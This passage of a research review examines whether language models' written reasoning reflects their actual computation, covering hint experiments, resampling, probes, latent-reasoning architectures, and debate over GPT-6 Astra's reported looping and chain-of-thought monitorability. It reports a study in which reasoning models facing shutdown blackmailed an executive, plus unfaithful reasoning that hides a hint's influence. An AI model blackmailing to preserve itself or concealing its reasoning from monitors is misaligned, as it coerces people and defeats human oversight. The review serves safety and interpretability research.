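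The clearest results come from group multiplication, where theory predicts the outcome. He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, then replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that had also gone through RL fell from 71–80% to the same level. A long product almost certainly needs more serial steps than a single pass has, so no training could have enabled these models to solve long enough inputs without using their written steps.

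Replacing a single step usually has a much smaller effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) swapped one step for text of the same length from the reasoning on another problem. Replacing a step that a truncation test had marked as dispensable lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a neighbouring step lowered it by 2 points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a benchmark with tightly linked steps, where replacing even an apparently dispensable step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

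### Planting a hint

Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning fully explains the answer. Researchers add a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question, select the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that reasoning models often left the hint out. According to Jia and Mu's summary, the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence less than 20% of the time.

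When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the text is a poor explanation, but the answer may still have depended on the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one. The study used a distilled 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 MMLU questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, the researchers chose one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of this reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The model finished the reasoning 100 times from each point.

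As more of the reasoning was transplanted into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The increase near the end is unsurprising, because by then the text argues openly for that answer. The earlier increase is more informative. With the hint gone, only the text could have carried its influence, so the text affected the answer without revealing the source of the bias.

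Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the question contained a hint. They selected the examples of reasoning by hand, and only from questions where the hint worked, so the experiment shows that nudging happens but not how common it is.

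*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It tests reasoning that never mentions the hint by replacing it with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. But calling the reasoning "faithful" is generous, since an explanation can pass this test while leaving out the decisive influence.

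### Reading the answer from early activations

Researchers can use probes to look for the answer inside the network while the model is still writing, without altering the text. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes for 12 tasks on two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7B model they had trained on the tasks with RL. In their parity task, the model counts in writing how often a digit occurs. Before the model had counted the last digit, the probes gave the right answer a probability of about 50%, which is chance. Immediately afterwards, the probability rose to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model.

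A probe can miss information that the network has. But Qwen3 models also scored near chance on parity when they had to answer without thinking first, so the network probably didn't have the answer until it finished counting.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were correct less often than the model's answers without reasoning. They look more like initial guesses than the result of a finished computation that the model then writes out.

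Xu and colleagues also used the signals to skip the reasoning whenever a probe was confident. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions and on none of the parity questions. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but it could not have fallen far, because the method skipped reasoning on an average of just 2.8% of the questions in a task.

Models seem to make some decisions before writing out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written a single token. Steering the model's activations along a direction associated with this decision reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often rationalised the new choice. Deciding whether to use a tool may take few dependent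 steps, so it is plausible that a single forward pass is often enough.

### Tracing causes along a sampled trace

To find out which sentences matter in a long piece of reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues cut the text just before a sentence, have the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence.

Suppose, with made-up counts, that a model partway through a problem writes "Let me convert this to decimal instead". With this sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer. When the model writes a new sentence in its place, 50 of 100 do, which suggests an effect of 30 points. But in 40 of the second 100 continuations, the new sentence has the same meaning as the original, and 32 of those 40 are right. The other 60 go in a different direction, and 18 of them, or 30%, are right. Compared with those 60, the original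 sentence raises accuracy from 30% to 80%.

Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of answers by their KL divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all answers. Here p is an answer's share without the sentence and q is its share with it. If all the wrong answers in the example are the same, this gives

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

If the calculation included the 40 paraphrases, it would give only 0.22.

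The researchers applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a distilled 14B model on ten hard maths problems. Sentences that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that carry out calculations. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the right answer is 19. In the 13th sentence the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually reaching the right answer rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point doesn't reveal this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

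The small effects of calculation sentences don't mean that the calculations happen elsewhere, because resampling measures whether the reasoning could have gone differently. In the table puzzle, a competent model will write 8 after 3 in practically every continuation, so removing the 8 and resampling would change almost nothing, even though the next pass may be unable to continue without that 8.

Bogdan and colleagues also traced attention from later sentences back to earlier ones. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads lowers accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones. Attention weights don't establish causation, so the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary-digits problem,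 blocking attention to the early decision to recheck the 20 changed the predictions for the sentence that compares 20 with 19 and for the one that finally explains the mistake.

The effects measured by blocking attention correlated only modestly with those measured by resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also captures indirect effects. But blocking attention also puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training.

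### Why one trace is not enough

Macar and colleagues argue that explaining a model's decision requires studying the whole distribution of traces it could have written, not just one. One reason is that an idea missing from one sentence may appear in a later one. In the made-up example, suppose that 40 of the 60 continuations that went in a different direction return to the decimal conversion later, and 16 of those 40 are right. The idea never appears in the other 20, and only 2 of those are right. Removing the idea completely then lowers accuracy from 80% to 10%. Macar and colleagues define an idea's resilience as the number of times they have to remove it before it stops reappearing.

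Sorting continuations by what the model wrote later doesn't randomise them, though, so those that never return to the conversion may differ in other ways. For example, the model may have become confident in a wrong answer early and stopped checking.

They applied the method to a scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The statements about survival were therefore probably not the reason for the blackmail, but resampling can't rule out that such a motive acts inside the network without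 appearing in the text.

### Does intervening change the mechanism?

Kang and colleagues at Brown University raise a more basic problem with tests that alter the text. They had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the written steps are 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit so that the second step began with 611 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641. Across 256 sums and five kinds of step, the model followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

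This looks like evidence that the model had often worked out the sum internally. But in this example the correct 511 still appears just before the altered 611, so the model could have read the answer there instead. When the researchers let the model keep writing after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 cases they checked by hand.

The model may, however, use a different mechanism once it detects an error. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from ordinary runs on 20 other sums and imposed them on the model while it processed altered text. In the second addition, the model followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust freely. When the imposed patterns came from altered runs, it followed the digit only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention alone doesn't explain the increase.

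The network apparently detects the inconsistency and directs attention away from the altered digit. When the digit is unaltered, the network probably does rely on it, contrary to what the simple corruption test suggests. The other kinds of step mostly showed weaker effects, and imposing attention patterns is itself an artificial intervention.

This also complicates the earlier test for the table puzzle, in which someone changes the written 8 to a 5. A model that still continues with 6 may have gone back to the table and found that 3 leads to 8.

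As a partial remedy, Macar and colleagues had already proposed inserting only text that the model might have written itself at that point. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The remedy works better for decisions than for arithmetic, because a model that can add will almost never write 611 on its own.

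Some conclusions also hold whatever mechanism the model switches to. If no single pass can solve a problem, the model can't reach the answer internally when its written reasoning is deleted. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the results on long group products, but it could apply to those on three-digit addition, which Kang and colleagues chose because the model might be able to do it with or without its written steps.

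### Easy questions and long serial problems

Differences in question difficulty explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on MMLU with how they reasoned on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another language model that read only the question and the text so far.

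On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the outside reader gained accuracy during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind the answer already represented in the network.

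Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident of the answer saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions is therefore not needed to reach the answer. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they usually reflect real uncertainty.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13B model's answers more often than a 175B model's on seven of eight tasks. When models added 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning mattered more for harder sums and less for larger models. Boppana and colleagues found a similar trend on MMLU. Probes could decode the answer early in the full DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but their accuracy started near chance in its 1.5B distilled version. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions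 hardly differed. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they should therefore write more reasoning after their answer is effectively fixed, unless the questions also get harder.

Long serial problems are at the other extreme. He et al. gave Qwen3 models a verbal version of their group task, in which the model tracks an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. With its full reasoning, the 32B model named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler in place of the reasoning, or with no reasoning, no Qwen3 model got above 3%. A network of this depth could in principle track four rotations in one forward pass, so the models needed the text even for problems well below the theoretical limit of a single pass.

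Most hard problems, however, consist of steps that are easy by themselves, so Kang and colleagues suspect that models will also recover from altered steps on harder tasks. A model may recover from almost any single altered step and still fail when all the reasoning is removed. In the table puzzle, it can repair one wrong digit with a single lookup if the digit before it is correct, but if all six are missing, it has to do six lookups in one pass. This may be why swapping one step tends to lower the score by two points or less, while erasing all the reasoning can lower it by more than fifty.

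## Are newer architectures moving computation back inside the network?

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. Several newer designs let results return without being written, so a model can perform more dependent steps between readable tokens. Researchers call this multi-step computation through activations instead of text "latent reasoning". A standard transformer can also learn to leave steps out of its text without any change to its architecture.

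How long a hidden chain can get depends on what each design carries forward.

| Route | What passes to the next step | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to skip written steps | Nothing new | One ordinary forward pass |
| Coconut and CODI | The final layer's vector, used as the next input in place of a token | One pass per latent vector |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The sampled token, mixed with the final layer's vector | Grows with every token |
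| Looped transformer | The vectors at each position, sent through the same layers again | Number of layers times number of loops |
| Diffusion model | A draft of the text, plus a vector for each position in it | One pass per round of revision |

### Learning to do without the written steps

Researchers train a model to skip steps by starting with full written solutions and gradually removing the steps until only the answer is left. The model still has only the serial depth of a single pass, so this training can only make better use of its existing layers.

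Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from tests of a different method, Coconut. It also starts with a model that writes its reasoning, but each stage of training replaces another written step with a latent vector. This vector is the final layer's activation from the previous position, fed directly back into the network as the next input. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require following three to six "is a" relationships while ignoring many distractors. GPT-2 Small solved 98% of them with Coconut, compared with 76% when trained only on final answers.

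When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short, the model almost always gave the same answer, even with no latent vectors. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. With the same training data, Coconut's latent mode was no more accurate on the logic puzzles than answering immediately. For CODI, a related method, the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points.

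Most of Coconut's gain on these puzzles therefore came from its training. The network learned from written steps how to solve the puzzles without writing them, which moved computation from the text back into the network. However, these are small models on artificial puzzles, and they may have found shortcuts instead of following the chain.

On school arithmetic, models given the same training still needed at least some of their latent vectors. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 30.1% of the problems when trained only on answers, 35.7% with Coconut, 56.0% with CODI and 59.4% with written reasoning. Written reasoning did better than latent reasoning when the training data was equal.

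### Feeding hidden states back as input

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. With Coconut, the pass that starts the reasoning produces the first latent vector, and each of the six vectors then goes through the network in turn. The model therefore runs seven passes in a row, or 84 layers, before it has to produce any text.

The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, keeps the written tokens and adds a hidden channel. According to Sebastian Raschka's review of looped and latent models, a learned gate combines each newly sampled token with the final hidden state from the previous position to form the next input. A reader can still see every token, but not the hidden state that now also passes from the top of the network to the bottom.

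For the 60-layer model described earlier, a full-bandwidth design could raise opaque serial depth from 5,160 to 51.6 million over 10,000 tokens, unless researchers could read the hidden channel.

So far, the practical effect looks small. In a 1-billion-parameter base model, the hidden channel shortened the written reasoning on MATH-500 without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. Raschka points out that the researchers didn't check whether adding more layers would also have shortened the reasoning.

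### Looping layers

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open looped transformer released in July 2026, runs its full stack of 22 layers twice in sequence, for a total of 44 layers of computation per token. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, which gives 192.

With the straightforward method for the table puzzle, Nanbeige's depth would allow 43 lookups per token instead of 21, and Ouro's would allow 191 instead of 47. Looping also reduces the need for separate copies of the lookup circuit, because a circuit in one layer can do a lookup in every round. But these counts are upper limits set by depth, and trained networks often fall far short of such limits.

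The second round takes as much computation as 22 additional layers would. Looping saves memory for the weights but not for the KV cache, since the same layer produces different keys and values in each round. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the rounds, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so the released version keeps a separate cache for each round. Separate caches also preserve the usual limit that hidden results can pass to later positions only at a later stage of the computation.

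More rounds of looping don't always help. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable. Ouro has a learned gate that can choose the output of an earlier round, but the released code still computes all four rounds.

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, takes looping much further. It has two initial layers, four layers that it repeats, and two final layers. The developers varied the number of loops during training, so a user can choose how many to run.

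| Huginn's loops | Layers of computation per token |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 |
| 32 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |
| 64 | 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 |

Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a text-completion test, mostly levels off after about eight loops, but the model benefits from more loops on GSM8K's maths problems and HumanEval's programming tasks. Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag in tests by Lanham and colleagues, and helped greatly on GSM8K in other tests. Extra serial computation seems to help on the same kinds of task whether it happens in loops or in text.

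*Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study in Raschka's review, examined the effects of looping on reasoning and memory separately. Looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics but left the amount of information a model could store almost unchanged. It may therefore help a model use facts better without storing more of them.

Developers have a financial reason to loop, but the benefit seems modest in a fair comparison. SMELT, a study from September 2026, compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, parameter counts and cache sizes. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and used narrower layers to offset the added computation. The researchers estimated from fitted scaling curves that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Because the study measured text prediction, it provides little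 evidence about how much reasoning the loops take over from the written text.

### What loops and written steps can each do in theory

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) represent a problem as a graph of operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. A model that writes one result at a time needs a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. A latent model can do all operations at the same depth in parallel, so it needs a number of iterations proportional only to the graph's depth.

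For the list of 1,000 permutations mentioned earlier, written reasoning that records every product takes 999 steps, while a sufficiently wide looped model takes about ten rounds. The straightforward method for the table puzzle is a chain of six lookups, so its size and depth are the same and looping has no such advantage.

Their formal result uses TC^k, a generalisation of TC0 that contains the problems threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth proportional to (log n)^k. With (log n)^k iterations, latent models can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while models that write the same number of steps stay within TC^(k−1). The gap is real if these classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume. However, the result compares equal numbers of steps, whereas real models write thousands of tokens but typically run only a few loops. The latent networks in the proof may also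 have to get wider as the problem grows.

Sampling tokens at random can make a model write 5 instead of 8, but it also gives written reasoning an advantage on some counting problems. These problems, such as finding the number of ways to satisfy a set of constraints, are intractable to solve exactly, but a model that samples its tokens can estimate the answer efficiently. Xu and Sato prove that, under standard assumptions, deterministic latent reasoning can't match this for some problems.

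Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a model that divides a computation between loops and text. If the model runs its layers L times per token, it can do L of the formerly written steps internally and write only every L-th result, which cuts both the number of tokens and the context it needs by a factor of L. With two loops, it could solve the table puzzle by writing only 6, 4 and 7, while 8, 1 and 0 would exist only as activations.

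The construction assumes that the cache already holds the right values when the model begins, and Zhou and Lu offer its implications for real language models only as conjectures. One is that a model might struggle to learn long hidden computations from text prediction alone, even though its architecture can express them. This is because training text such as "6, 4, 7" doesn't show that the network should compute 8, 1 and 0 in between.

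### Do latent steps run in order?

Small latent models sometimes compute the expected intermediate results. Most of the evidence comes from CODI, which trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode the network writes out its reasoning, and in student mode it produces a fixed number of latent vectors instead. Training pulls the student's activations just before the answer toward the teacher's.

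In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it three-step word problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then every member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to an activation to see which tokens it makes most likely. The 8 appeared in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth.

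They confirmed this with activation patching. Replacing these two vectors with averages from other problems left accuracy unchanged when those problems had the same intermediate values, but lowered it when the values differed. Patching a different value into the fifth vector sometimes changed the answer to the one that value implied, but usually didn't, partly because the original numbers were still in the prompt.

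Cywinski and colleagues tested how much the latent vectors can do by themselves by averaging away the specific numbers in the prompt. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with the usual 55%. The vectors carry useful results, but the model also relies on computation it does while reading the prompt.

The gains from latent reasoning were correspondingly uneven. The same network scored as follows in its three modes.

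| Test | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Six latent vectors matched written reasoning fairly closely in this model, but the model gained much less from written reasoning than large reasoning models do, so its performance doesn't show that a few latent vectors could replace thousands of words.

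Longer chains expose a weakness. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model to take a running result, multiply it by the next number in a list, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 6, 9, 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On two-step problems, the intermediate result (the 5) was readable in the latent vectors, while the last number in the list went directly to the answer position, where the network combined the two. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's access to the latent reasoning, accuracy fell to 3.8%. On three-step problems, the model also formed both intermediate results.

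On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. A four-step problem has three intermediate results, and the model had six latent vectors, so it had enough passes to compute them one by one. But training didn't lead it to do that. The 32-layer networks in the table experiments also left much of their depth unused.

The divisor, 50, helps explain how the model could skip steps. If the next number is 10, multiplying by it leaves a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, whatever the running result was. Much of the earlier history then stops mattering, so the model can work mainly with the end of the list. With a prime divisor, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of that prime keeps all the possible results distinct, so the whole history still matters. For prime divisors, the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely vanished and accuracy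 dropped.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions in the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI models. When the models solved arithmetic problems correctly, a search through each vector's ten most likely tokens found a full, correct solution up to 65–93% of the time. The search succeeded less often when the model's answer was wrong. Finding all the right numbers in plausible positions is weaker evidence than patching, but the researchers did check for chance matches, using solutions to unrelated problems as a baseline.

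All these models learned from human-readable solutions, which probably made their latent steps more readable. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained only by reinforcement learning, without written solutions to imitate, could develop representations that are much harder to decode.

### How much can a diffusion model hide between drafts?

A text diffusion model revises a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies one that Google DeepMind adapted from a Gemma 4 model. The model starts with a canvas of random tokens. In each pass through the network, it predicts a token for every position, keeps the high-confidence predictions and randomises the others. When the canvas is finished, its text becomes part of the prompt for the next canvas.

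The model also passes a vector for each position from one round to the next. This vector is the average of the embeddings (input vectors) of all tokens in the model's vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3 at some position, the next round receives a mix of 70% of the vector for 8 and 30% of the vector for 5, whereas an ordinary model would have to write one digit or the other.

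Opaque serial depth depends on whether these intermediate states count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth for a context of about 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure applies only if the model runs all 48 possible rounds. It normally stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large, still roughly ten times that of Gemma 4.

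The researchers tested which assumption is better by restricting the vectors to each position's eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Under either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so its performance on these tasks didn't depend on anything else in the vectors.

The tokens that passed the 3% threshold were mostly guesses at the final text, usually matching or resembling the token that ended up in the same position or a nearby one. This supports the lower depth figure, although the top-eight lists contained many tokens with no clear meaning. When one token already has most of the probability, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

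Reading every draft doesn't show how one leads to the next. Any position can influence any other, so the end of a passage can affect its beginning, and the researchers found examples of reasoning out of order. They also warn that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which keeps the hidden vectors close to the embeddings of real tokens. A different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the same kind of channel much less readable.

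### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

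OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny the looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's statement.

Looping adds computation before each token, and a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Raschka, who considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, describes Astra as a reasoning model like its predecessors. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, overstated the change by writing that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

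If Pachocki's statement is right, an Astra pass is at most twice as deep as a GPT-4 pass. For hidden reasoning, the total depth matters more than whether it comes from extra layers or from loops. A 32-layer model that runs twice has as many sequential layers as a 64-layer model that runs once, and sharing weights between the runs restricts what the looped model can compute. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, on the assumption that the network has fewer layers than GPT-4.

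Even a factor of two could matter, though. The same post cites an estimate from experiments on open models that a 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, from 3.5 minutes to 22. The estimate is shaky because of several confounders, and according to the post, loops would probably help less than separate layers. Still, a small ratio of depths isn't enough to establish that the gain in unwritten reasoning was small.

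Others disputed how much a limit on depth protects. Fabien Roger had proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if it does no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. By his count, a GPT-3 pass takes about 400, so this would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving objected that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much computation, and that a limit in the hundreds would be nearly meaningless. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth is far stricter than Roger's threshold, but no one has proved what limit would be safe.

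After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt's main worry was that OpenAI might have trained a model that works with many loops and set the number low for now. Greenblatt asked whether raising the number, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, would make Astra much more capable, and whether the architecture would make it natural to scale up depth in future models.

Huginn shows that such a dial is possible, since users can choose between 8 and 64 loops. Other results suggest that adding loops may not be worthwhile. According to an AI-written survey of the research included in the forum post, some looped models become unreliable beyond the number of loops they were trained with. Larger models have also tended to use fewer loops, with only two in the largest, a 20-billion-parameter model. The post's author hadn't read most of the papers. Still, Nanbeige's small gain from a third loop also suggests that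 extra loops may add little. None of these results comes from a model of Astra's size, so Greenblatt's questions remain open.

### Do shorter traces mean more hidden reasoning?

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki had attributed the broader decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture, so looping may not explain the difference.

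Raschka makes a similar argument about the length of the reasoning. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, but this may be because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and people don't usually infer from this that more of Sol's reasoning is hidden.

This is a good argument against inferring looping from short traces, but it leaves open whether a shorter trace reflects fewer mistakes or more computation inside the network. Suppose a weaker model solves the table puzzle by writing 8, 5, "wait", 6, 1, 4, 0, 7. A stronger model might avoid the mistake and write 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7, still doing one lookup per pass. Or it might write only 6, 4 and 7 and do the other lookups inside the network. Astra does skip elementary steps, which suggests that at least some of the change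 comes from moving computation inside the network.

In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that base models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improved this no-CoT reasoning. Ordinary progress in pretraining can therefore move reasoning steps out of the text even without looping, and looping may add to the effect.

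Later announcements haven't settled how Astra works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, which fits both explanations for shorter traces. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described GPT-6 Astra as only reportedly looped. In the post, draganover calls on all frontier developers to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

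### Most long computations still need the text

Looping probably moves some computation back inside the network for short runs of easy steps, but it can't do so for long chains while the number of loops stays small. In Zhou and Lu's construction, doubling the number of loops at best halves the number of written steps, so a computation that took 10,000 written steps would still take at least 5,000. By contrast, writing 10,000 tokens instead of answering immediately multiplies the available serial depth by about 10,000.

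Hidden channels between tokens could change this much more, because the depth of computation through them keeps growing as the model reasons. But Coconut, CODI and the full-bandwidth transformer have shown only limited benefits, in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. CODI stopped forming a full chain of results at four steps. DiffusionGemma is a larger model with a hidden channel, but it worked just as well when researchers reduced that channel to a few likely tokens.

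For now, newer architectures seem to modestly increase what a model can do between written tokens, but models still depend on text for their longest computations. The evidence is weakest for the most capable models, whose developers publish the least about their architecture. Measuring Astra's no-CoT time horizon at several loop counts would be more informative than measuring the length of its reasoning, because it would directly show how much more work each additional loop lets the model do without written reasoning.

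## What do forward passes compute while a model reasons in writing?

Each forward pass still has something to compute when a model writes down its steps. Researchers have traced parts of this computation in several models. They know most about passes that answer a question immediately, and less about those in the middle of a chain of thought.

### How researchers find a circuit

Activation patching is the standard tool. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to study how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's output with the one it gave on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the right answer, 158, should become less probable, and 38 should become more probable. With p for a probability before patching and p* for the same probability afterwards, they measured the effect as

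½ × [(p*(38) − p(38)) / p(38) + (p(158) − p*(158)) / p*(158)].

Suppose that patching one layer raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2. The two terms are 2 and 3, so the effect is their average, 2.5. Components with a large average effect over many prompts are candidates for the circuit.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component by setting the component's output to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used averages because zeros disrupted the rest of the model's computation. Both methods can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Researchers can also ablate everything outside the circuit to measure how much of the full model's performance the circuit achieves by itself. For arithmetic in Llama3-8B,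 the circuit achieved 96%.

Attribution graphs show how a forward pass gets from a prompt to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feedforward layers. The substitute has 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given text, and a feature often stands for a recognisable concept. The graph for a prompt shows which active features strengthen or weaken which others. The researchers grouped related features by hand, then tested the graph's predictions by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

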